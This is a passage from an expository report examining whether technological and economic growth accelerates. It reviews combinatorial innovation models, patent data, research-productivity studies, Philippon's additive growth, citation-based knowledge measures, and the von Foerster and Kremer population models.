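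The networks stayed small even though each new circuit increased the number of possible combinations. The program could test only a limited number of combinations per step and had a finite list of needs to meet. A simpler model without these two limits behaves very differently.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation based on this idea (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"):

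M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)

M is the number of existing items, μ is the share that becomes obsolete at each step, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yield something new. The sum runs from pairs (i = 2) up to the combination of all M items.

If that fraction is the same for every size, the sum is α · (2^M − M − 1), which more than doubles with each added item. Starting from two items, with α = 1 and no obsolescence, the number of items goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10³⁸. With α = 0.01, the model takes about 50 steps to add a third item, then about 35 more to pass ten billion.

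The long flat stretch and the sudden rise have the same cause. A new item can join any of the old combinations or be left out, so it at least doubles the number of options. Each wait for a new item is therefore at most half as long as the one before. If the first wait is 10 steps, the following ones are at most 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. In a version with continuous time, M becomes infinite by time 20.

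Obsolescence hardly helps, because it either delays the explosion or makes the system die out. With α = 0.01 and two initial items, the system dies out if the obsolescence rate μ is above 0.005 and explodes if it is below. At μ = 0.004999, the explosion comes after 686 steps instead of 85.

The explosion can also arrive without warning. Cortês and colleagues added a second source of novelty, improvements to single items, which makes M grow by 1% per step. With α at one in a million, combinations still contribute only about 3% as much as improvements at step 180, so the curve looks like an ordinary exponential. Combinations take over at around step 210, when there are only about 17 items. On this model, a century of steady growth would not rule out an explosion next year, which makes the model very hard to test.

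The fit to history is weak evidence too. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) compares a version of the model with world economic output over the past 2,000 years. Both show a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, but the paper acknowledges that population growth could explain this shape. A standard model without combinations could also produce it if the rate at which new goods appear rose over one or two centuries for some other reason.

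A fixed α is also implausible. American patent examiners distinguish about 161,000 kinds of technology. If every subset of them were equally likely to yield an invention, that chance would have to be extremely small, or the explosion would already have happened. Cortês and colleagues therefore also let α fall by a constant factor with each extra item in the combination. Nobody has measured this factor for real technology, but in the model, starting from two items, the explosion comes after 18 steps if the factor is 10, 144 if it is 100 and 1,392 if it is 1,000.

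### A case that can be solved by hand

The sensitivity is easier to see if only pairs can combine. M inventions form about M²/2 pairs. If each pair yields a new invention at a rate of a per year, then

dM/dt = (a/2) · M²

In terms of Jones's growth equation this is β = −1, with existing technology helping the search. The solution is

M = M₀ / (1 − a · M₀ · t/2)

which becomes infinite at t = 2/(a · M₀). With a = 0.01 and ten initial inventions, that happens at t = 20. There are 20 inventions at t = 10, 40 at t = 15 and 200 at t = 19.

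| a | Inventions at t = 5 | Inventions at t = 15 | Time at which M becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11.4 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.009 | 12.9 | 31 | 22.2 |
| 0.010 | 13.3 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.011 | 13.8 | 57 | 18.2 |
| 0.020 | 20 | already infinite | 10 |

After five years, the rows for 0.009 and 0.011 differ by less than one invention, but their end dates are four years apart. Chance makes the end date even harder to forecast. With a = 0.01, about three inventions should arrive in the first five years. A forecaster who saw only two would put the end date at year 30, and one who saw five would put it at year 15.

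The date also depends on the number of initial inventions. With 11 instead of 10, it moves from 20 to 18.2. If combinations of any size count, the formula in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) implies that each additional initial invention halves the time to infinity.

The value of a need not stay constant. If it halved at t = 10, the end date would move from 20 to 30. If it fell in inverse proportion to M, because a growing share of pairs turned out to be useless, growth would be only exponential.

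One reason for *a* to fall is that old inventions stop being useful as parts. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) starts from the same equation for pairs but lets an invention's chance of being combined fade as newer ones accumulate. If the chance fades exponentially, only a roughly fixed number of recent inventions remain usable. The number of usable pairs then stops rising, so growth is hyperbolic at first and linear later. If the chance fades more slowly, as a power of age, the explosion can still happen.

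### Too many combinations to test

The economist Martin Weitzman accepted that possible combinations multiply explosively but thought the resources to develop them would run short. In *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), he compares research to a station that cross-pollinates plant varieties. Crossing existing ideas produces hybrids, some of them promising, but people have to spend money and effort to make a promising one usable.

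He assumes that developing ideas takes two inputs, promising hybrids and resources, and that doubling both doubles the output of finished ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If laboratories can develop only 100 hybrids a year, they will finish about 100 a year whether they start with a hundred ideas or a thousand. Once hybrids are plentiful, the output of new ideas depends only on resources.

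Growth then depends on the research budget. With a fixed budget, the number of ideas rises by about the same amount each year. If a country spends a fixed share of its income on research and income rises in proportion to ideas, ideas and income both grow exponentially, because new ideas raise income and so increase the research budget.

Weitzman's result requires that the chance of a hybrid succeeding does not fall too fast. According to Caminati, Ola Olsson disputed this. Olsson argued that only compatible ideas combine, so researchers working on familiar problems gradually use up the nearby combinations, and progress stops until a scientific revolution opens new ones. Olsson treats these revolutions as random and does not explain them. Caminati adds that new components create new dependencies between parts, which make search harder, while modular designs reduce those dependencies. He concludes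 that returns to research follow no lawlike pattern over long periods.

### Finds that get rarer

The economist Samuel Kortum modelled research without combinations. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997), researchers draw techniques at random from a fixed population, as in Muth's theory. A technique earns a patent only if it beats the best one so far for its product.

After K draws, the chance that the next one is the best yet is 1/K. Suppose researchers have made 1,000 draws for each of a million products and make 40 more per product this year. They will find about 40,000 improvements. To keep finding 40,000 a year, they will have to increase the number of draws by 4% a year. Kortum used this result to explain why American patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply.

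Productivity had grown steadily over the same period, so the average percentage improvement per patent must have stayed the same. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), argues that this requires a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β). Very good techniques are then rare but not extremely rare, and the best of K draws grows as K^(1/β). If the total number of draws grows 4% a year and β is 2, productivity grows 2% a year.

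In this model nothing speeds up unless research does. The economy's growth ultimately comes from a rising population, which supplies more researchers.

### When combinations give only steady growth

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) adds combinations to Kortum's model. He treats each idea as a recipe made from some of N known ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N possible recipes, and the economy uses the best one.

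He then replaces the Pareto distribution with a thin-tailed one, in which outstanding recipes are much rarer. In the simplest case the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e^(−θx), where θ is a constant. With K recipes, the best productivity is then about (ln K)/θ, so doubling the number of recipes raises it by a fixed amount. Since K is 2^N,

best productivity ≈ N · (ln 2)/θ

Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, and each doubling adds a fixed amount to productivity. The extreme rarity of better recipes offsets the exponential growth in combinations, so if the number of ingredients grows 2% a year, productivity does too.

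In Jones's model, the ingredients themselves come from research. Their number follows his 1995 growth equation, so steady growth again requires a growing number of researchers.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. The table applies Jones's formulas to several distributions, with ingredients growing 2% a year in every row.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Best recipe grows in line with | Resulting growth in productivity |
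|---|---|---|
| Pareto (thick tail) | 2^(N/β) | Double exponential, with a growth rate that doubles every 35 years |
| Lognormal | e^√N, apart from constants | Double exponential, with a growth rate that doubles every 69 years |
| Exponential | N | 2% a year |
| Normal | √N | 1% a year |
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | ln N | A fixed amount each year |

The first two rows give Kurzweil's curve, and the last gives linear growth. The supply of combinations is the same in every row. The rows differ only in how likely a randomly chosen recipe is to be extremely good, and nobody has directly observed how recipe quality is distributed.

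Jones also assumes that researchers learn the quality of every recipe their ingredients allow. Three hundred ingredients make about 10⁹⁰ recipes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so researchers could not test them one by one. He answers that most combinations are obviously bad. The economist George Akerlof reportedly remarked that most would be like chicken ice cream, and chess grandmasters find good moves without working through every line of play. This is plausible for familiar ingredients but less convincing for new ones, where people often have to try a combination to learn that it fails. Weitzman's limit would apply in those cases.

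In the model, each recipe's quality is independent of the others', but real recipes that share most of their ingredients are probably about equally good. Jones expects the result to hold if this similarity in quality fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but leaves the question open.

### New combinations and new components

Patents offer some evidence on which of these accounts is closer to the truth. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, and when they introduce a code they also apply it to older patents. The researchers could therefore count new components, meaning codes that appeared for the first time, separately from new combinations of codes.

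Until about 1870, patents, technology codes and combinations of codes all grew exponentially together. After that, new codes became much rarer, while patents and new combinations kept growing. In an earlier version of their paper, Youn and colleagues report that about 60% of new patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, a proportion that stayed nearly constant for two centuries. The share of patents with only one code fell from almost half in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

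Some of the slowdown in new codes may come from delays by examiners, since a capability that appeared shortly before 2010 might not yet have had its own code. But such delays can't explain a slowdown that began around 1870, so invention does seem to have come to rely mainly on recombining existing components.

Inventors are also far from running out of combinations. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion triples, while the patent office had issued only several million patents by 2010. This supports Weitzman's view that ideas to test are abundant, but it doesn't show how many of the untried combinations have any value. Youn and colleagues give espresso-making toothbrushes as an example of a combination without value.

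The constant 60% doesn't suggest an explosion either, because new combinations grew only in step with patents. In recent decades the combinations also became narrower. After the Second World War, only about 30% of patents with several codes had all of them in one broad class of technology. That share began to rise around 1970 and reached about 50%, even though more than half of all American patents date from after 1980.

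Another study, by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, found that the share of patents with new combinations rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to over 75%, according to Jones. The two studies disagree about whether recombination has become more important, but neither finds that it has become less so. Akcigit and colleagues also found that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Inventions therefore seem to age slowly, so the ageing that Solé and colleagues describe is unlikely to have slowed progress so far.

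Kortum's and Jones's models make different predictions about the number of patents. With a Pareto distribution, each improvement is large, so a constant number per year is enough for steady growth. With a thin tail, each improvement is small in percentage terms, so the number has to rise exponentially. Kortum pointed out that American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 they received 186,000, and the patent office granted 390,000 in all.

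Jones takes the rise as support for thin tails. Legal changes since 1980 may have made patents easier to get, so he also counts "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. This count rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, but hardly at all between 1950 and 1980, while income per person grew at a fairly steady rate throughout. The evidence favours Jones over Kortum, but the breakthrough count is a weak basis for choosing between distributions because it moves so differently from the economy.

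In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the 2016 study, Solé, Amor and Valverde fitted a hyperbola to American patents since 1980 and forecast that it would reach infinity in 2027. They warned that it was hard to decide which years to include. They had found three different growth patterns in the full record since 1835, and the middle one was slower than exponential. The 2016 version leaves the forecast out.

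The fitted curve implies that the total number of patents grew by about 11% in 2019. The 390,000 patents granted that year increased the total of roughly ten million by only about 4%, even though inventors were still combining technologies and had more possible combinations than ever. Recombination can cause acceleration, as the logic circuits show, but the pace depends on how many combinations work, how much better the good ones are and how many people can test them. Any of these can change, so acceleration caused by recombination can end.

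## Research effort and measured productivity

New combinations need people to test them, and four economists, among them Charles Jones, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of several technologies with the research behind them. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They define

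research productivity = yearly percentage growth ÷ effective researchers

The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the average income of men with a university degree. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers both times. Some of the money buys equipment, so the figure is not a headcount.

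If ideas are not getting harder to find in this sense (β = 0 in Jones's growth equation), a fixed number of effective researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year. The table gives some of the results.

| Subject | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
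| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Cancer deaths, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease deaths, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
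| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

For chips, the researchers assumed steady growth of 35% a year, so the 18-fold fall in research productivity simply reflects an 18-fold rise in research effort. For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. TFP growth slowed by a factor of less than two, and rising effort accounts for the rest of the 41-fold fall in research productivity.

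Bloom and colleagues used a different measure for medicine, because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. They measured output in years of life saved, and effort by the number of published papers and clinical trials. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. It had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

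### How growth stayed steady

Research productivity can fall for decades without slowing a technology's progress if research effort rises fast enough. In Jones's equation, a research workforce that grows at a steady rate keeps the technology improving at a steady rate, even though each researcher adds a shrinking percentage.

This is how a search that gets harder should behave. It also explains why research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have a much smaller β in the table. Doubling TFP cuts research productivity by a factor of about ten, whereas each doubling of the transistor count took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. But the chip industry went through more than twenty doublings, so the small declines compounded into a larger one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the demand for better chips made the extra research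 worth paying for.

With β = 0.2 and the research workforce held at its 1971 level, the equation implies that the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of three million-fold. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight. On these figures, Moore's law depended on a growing workforce.

The β of 0.2 for chips offers Kurzweil some support. Blind trial and error among a fixed set of designs gives a β of at least 1 for components of ordinary difficulty. Chip makers apparently did better, perhaps because each generation of chips and tools helped them develop the next. But progress speeds up with a fixed number of researchers only if β is negative, and cotton is the only technology in the study for which it was.

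### Objections to the measure of effort

The 18-fold figure for chips depends on whose research is counted, and ranges from 8 to 26 under narrower and broader definitions. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, because Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The study covers 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers to avoid this distortion, but unrecorded early research would still exaggerate the rise. If half the effort of 1971 is missing, the true factor is 9.

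Clancy cites the technologist Henry Kressel, who points out that much chip research aims to save energy, which a transistor count doesn't measure. The measure of research effort for the whole economy includes spending on software, books, music and films, but leaves out research abroad. The rising number of medical papers might reflect pressure to publish rather than more work, although Clancy notes that the number of papers per author was remarkably stable through the twentieth century.

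Duplicated research also affects the estimate. Bloom and colleagues set λ, the exponent that adjusts for duplicated work, at 1, which makes no adjustment. At 0.75, an 18-fold rise in spending counts as about a 9-fold rise in useful effort. Corrections like these change the size of the fall in measured productivity, but only several large errors in the same direction would remove it.

A different objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Research on horses may run into diminishing returns just as someone invents the car. The economy-wide figures partly address this, since TFP should capture gains from cars as well as from better horses. So do figures for 469 companies with three decades of data, since those companies could change products. With sales growth as the measure of output, their research productivity fell 9-fold on average. The sample leaves out decades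 in which a company's sales shrank, but the fall was still 8-fold when the researchers kept those companies in and replaced low or negative growth with 1% a year. Sales are a rough proxy for ideas, since a firm can also sell more by entering a bigger market.

None of this shows why research productivity fell. The estimates of β rest on the assumption that advancing technology made further advances harder. Clancy lists other possibilities, including an ageing scientific workforce, companies doing less basic science and the pressure to collect citations. If chip research had instead become less productive with each passing year, whatever the state of the technology, a workforce kept at its 1971 size would have raised the transistor count about 130-fold by 2014. The two explanations would be hard to separate by plotting progress against cumulative effort, because the technology advanced as the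 years passed. Under either explanation, a fixed workforce would have produced only a tiny fraction of the actual gain.

### Percentages or fixed amounts

Other critics accept the data but reject the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, and it would be strange if that took no extra people.

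The choice of output measure can reverse the result. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors that a doubling adds rose about three million-fold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18 if output is measured as percentage growth, but rose by a factor of about 165,000 if it is measured as transistors added.

Corn is a less extreme case. According to Clancy, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields climbed from about 100 bushels to 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5% of the yield to 1.0%. Whether research had diminishing returns therefore depends on whether yield growth is measured in percent or in bushels.

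In Jones's equation, this disagreement is about whether β = 0 or β = 1 is the normal case, where β = 1 means that constant effort adds a constant amount. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their benchmark, β = 0, is the relevant one for Kurzweil's law, which is about percentage growth. A technology with β = 1 and a fixed workforce slows down on a logarithmic chart, however large its absolute gains.

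### Philippon's straight line

The economist Thomas Philippon asked whether productivity had grown exponentially at all. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he set American total factor productivity to 1 in 1947 and found that it rose by about 0.0245 each year until 2019. Annual growth therefore fell from 2.45% at the start to about 0.9% at the end. On this view, the productivity slowdown occurred because a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

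Philippon fitted both curves to data from 1947–1983, where they looked equally good, and used them to predict 1984–2019. The straight line's predictions were much closer. He then repeated the test year by year on records going back to 1890, each time extrapolating a weighted average of past changes that reacts about as slowly as a 20-year moving average. The table gives the typical errors as a share of each country's average TFP.

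| Data | Years ahead | Constant amounts | Constant percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

Over the full period, the straight line did better in all 23 countries. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods in a follow-up, *Is Growth Additive?*, even when they gave the additive model a low prior probability. They also found that professional forecasters' predictions fit the additive model better.

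These are proper forecasting tests, which most claims about growth curves lack. But they compare only two curves. A curve whose growth rate declines slowly for some other reason, such as slower growth in research, might have forecast as well as the straight line.

The line also can't be extended very far back. If American TFP had always risen by 0.0245 a year, it would have been zero in 1906. Philippon therefore needs a break around 1930, when the yearly gain jumped after factories and homes had adopted electricity. He finds earlier breaks in British income per person, in the late 1600s and around 1830. The long record is a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, and the acceleration happens at the breaks. The method doesn't rule out another upward break, and Nordhaus looks for signs of one in his tests for runaway economic growth. Breaks can also be downward, as when the yearly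 gain fell by more than half in both Japan and the euro area after 1990.

Whether TFP growth looks linear also depends on how TFP is defined. In Philippon's most linear series, better education counts as part of technology. Without education, the yearly gains shrink slightly over time, though not by a statistically significant amount. Economists can also define technology as multiplying labour alone, which amounts to raising TFP to a power of about 1.4. A quantity and its 1.4th power can't both grow linearly, but Philippon finds that TFP with education and the labour-multiplying measure without it are about equally linear. He prefers the first partly for convenience. TFP can also change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Clancy mentions work by Dietrich Vollrath, who traced part of the recent American slowdown to spending on services and to workers moving less between regions.

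Research productivity still falls when measured by the absolute yearly gain in TFP, the critics' own standard. If research effort grew at its long-run average of 4.3% a year, it rose about 13-fold between 1947 and 2007. The yearly gain in TFP stayed the same, so each effective researcher added about a thirteenth as much in 2007 as in 1947.

The deeper disagreement is about how far one discovery speeds up later ones. Philippon imagines America's productivity boom of the 1930s arriving twenty years earlier. TFP today would be 58% higher if growth is exponential, because the gain compounds, but only about 10% higher if growth is additive. He finds the first figure implausible, since a better microscope may lead to new medicines but the medicines do not lead to better microscopes. The law of accelerating returns requires loops in which discoveries improve the tools that led to them, and Philippon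 grants that computing may contain one. He thinks Moore's law is probably "better than linear but worse than exponential", which in Jones's equation puts β between 0 and 1, the range that includes the estimate of 0.2.

### An index made of logarithms

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* uses citations to reach a conclusion like Philippon's. It covers 213 million publications and 7.6 million American patents. For each year, the researchers built the network of all citations up to then and calculated a "knowledge quantification index". The index is the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. One entropy ignores how the papers build on each other and the other accounts for it, so the difference is meant to show how much that structure reduces uncertainty.

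The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose almost in a straight line from 1920 to 2020. The researchers fitted straight and exponential curves to the first 70% of the data and extended them over the last 30%, and the straight line matched better. Within single disciplines they found straight segments joined at breakpoints where the pace changes, as in Philippon's data. These breakpoints were often close to years with highly disruptive papers.

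The entropy of N equally likely items is log₂ N, so if N doubles every 15 years, entropy rises by one bit every 15 years. An index built from entropies may therefore rise linearly when the network grows exponentially, whatever the papers contain. Patents fit this explanation less well, because their number grew more slowly and their index was still close to linear, but that series covers only thirty years. Calculating the index for artificial networks that grow exponentially and have random citations would be a good test of the explanation.

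The study's second test uses 61 mathematical conjectures proved between 1962 and 2019. The time from conjecture to proof showed no clear trend, which the researchers take as a sign of steady progress. But this time doesn't measure how many theorems are proved. If mathematicians posed and proved twice as many conjectures every decade, the average time to proof could stay the same while the number of theorems grew exponentially. The list also leaves out unproved conjectures, which are likely to be the hardest.

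### What a million times more transistors buys

Logarithms also appear in the use of technology, where they are less of an artefact. A chess program searches a branching tree of possible moves. If searching one move further by either player takes six times as much computation, and computing power doubles every two years, the program can search one move further about every five years. Search depth therefore grows linearly while computing power grows exponentially. Kurzweil grants that chess ratings also rose roughly in a straight line as computing power grew exponentially.

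Ratings are logarithmic, so this does not count against him if the measure that matters is the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But the number of moves ahead the machine can search still grows steadily, without accelerating.

Many uses probably fall between the two. If a chip's usefulness grows as its transistor count to the power 0.1, a thousandfold increase in transistors doubles its usefulness. Usefulness then still grows exponentially, but at a tenth of the rate, and β rises from 0.2 to 2. This would partly explain why chips and the economy look so different in the table. Nobody has measured the right exponent, and it surely varies from weather forecasting to word processing. We therefore can't infer how fast the benefits grew from transistors or calculations per dollar, or conclude from the slow growth of TFP that chips failed to improve.

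### Missing references and declining disruption

Claims that science is slowing depend on measurement just as much. The best known comes from Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive. (Funk is also an author of the linear-knowledge study.) Their measure, the CD index, looks at later papers and asks whether they cite a given paper, the older works in its reference list, or both:

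CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the given paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. The score is close to 1 for a paper that replaces earlier work and below zero for one that consolidates it. Across about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score fell sharply over several decades.

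In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues replied that missing data had produced much of the decline. If the database has no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so j and k are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such entries were common in the early decades and became rarer. Holst and colleagues checked original documents and found that most of these papers had references that the database had failed to record.

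The effect can be large. If the true average is 0.02 every year, but the database lacks references for 40% of papers at the start and 5% at the end, the measured average falls from 0.41 to 0.07, or by 83%.

Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains after they exclude papers without recorded references. But reference lists have also grown longer, which alone lowers the index. If ten later papers cite only the given paper and 90 cite only its references, the paper scores 0.10. If a longer reference list raises the 90 to 180, the score drops to about 0.05, even though the paper's influence is unchanged. Some decline may well be real, but its size is much less certain than it appeared in the original charts.

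Other signs of slowing have similar problems. Clancy reports that the share of Nobel Prizes in science going to discoveries from the preceding twenty years has fallen from nearly 90% to about half. This could mean that recent discoveries are less important, but a growing supply of great discoveries would also lengthen the wait, because the number of prizes is fixed. Another study counted exceptional scientists in two reference works and found that their share of the population had fallen since about 1950. But compilers need time to recognize important scientists, as they did with Huebner's inventions, and the study can only approximately correct for this delay statistically.

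Even an accurate measure of the average paper's disruptiveness would not settle whether progress has slowed. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew much larger. The average paper became less disruptive, but breakthroughs still came at about the same rate, with far more researchers at work.

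## World population and economic output

A growing research workforce ultimately needs a growing population, and in 1960 world population seemed to be heading for infinity. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted the hyperbola

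N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Since the date had a margin of error of five and a half years, they can hardly have meant the exact day seriously. It has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

Animals in a fixed environment compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected human population to follow a hyperbola instead, because people can communicate and cooperate, which might make a larger population better at feeding itself. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and in their fit the two were almost exactly proportional.

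| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the formula's only errors were underestimates of world population. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that the formula was still too low in 1994, about halfway to the 2026 date.

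Population growth fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, some twenty years before the population itself fell below the formula's curve. The formula requires population to grow by 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.6% in 1965, 1.9% in 1975, 2.4% in 1985 and 14% in 2020. In the figures that the economist Michael Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), growth peaked at about 2.0% a year in the 1960s and had slipped to 1.8% by the 1980s. The population stayed above the curve for so long after growth slowed because it had started above it.

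The fit failed because people had fewer children. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures. Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that growth had to stop somehow, and suggested that governments might hold down family size. But their formula contained only the number of people, so it could not represent how rising income and education affected births.

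### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. He starts with output Y:

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Here p stands for population, A for technology and T for land, whose amount never changes and can be set to 1. The exponent α is below 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A · p^(α−1). Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles at

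p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, doubling the level of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people, with income per person unchanged.

The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. Everyone can use an invention once someone has made it, and Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of making one. Technology then grows at the rate g · p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two halves gives

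(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)] · p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's hyperbola.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. The slope was almost the same when he used only the data after 200 BCE.

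The loop can work even if ideas get harder to find. Kremer repeated the derivation with Jones's growth equation, and in the notation used here the growth rate of population becomes proportional to

p^(λ − β(1−α))

With λ = 1 and α = 2/3, population growth speeds up as long as β is below 3. Each new idea may take many more people to find than the last, but it also allows more people to be fed. A long acceleration in population growth therefore need not conflict with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

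The result is sensitive to the numbers, however. In the 2020 version of their study, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the whole American economy. With that value, the exponent would be slightly negative and population growth would slow. If the model also includes capital, and land accounts for only a tenth of output, the exponent is 0.69 and growth speeds up again. It is also doubtful whether a β estimated for twentieth-century America applies to early farmers.

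Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration ended. Human populations have a maximum growth rate, so once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per person rises. Above a certain income, people choose to have fewer children, and population growth falls while technology continues to advance. Kremer wrote this two decades after population growth had peaked, and he took the effect of income on births from existing evidence, so the model explains the slowdown only after the fact.

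### Regions cut off from one another

World population and technology both rose over time, so a single world series can't show which caused which. Kremer used the end of the last ice age as a better test. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have been more advanced and more densely populated when Europeans restored contact around 1500.

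| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. They had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers only 680 square kilometres, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

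If technology were unrelated to land area, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. That is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. A larger landmass also tends to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, which could help farming spread regardless of the number of inventors.

The model fits the quantities less well than the ranking. To match the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500, Kremer had to assume that population affected growth about six times as strongly as in his regressions on world data. Even then, the model gave the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of his estimate. He suggests that the starting population may have been higher than he assumed, or that land quality differed.

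The test still counts against a law under which technology speeds up with time alone, because all four regions had the same 11,500 years to develop technology. The test also doesn't depend on whether the hyperbola continued after 1960. For thousands of years, more people may well have produced more ideas, which in turn led to more people, until more ideas stopped having that effect.

### Eras of growth or one random curve

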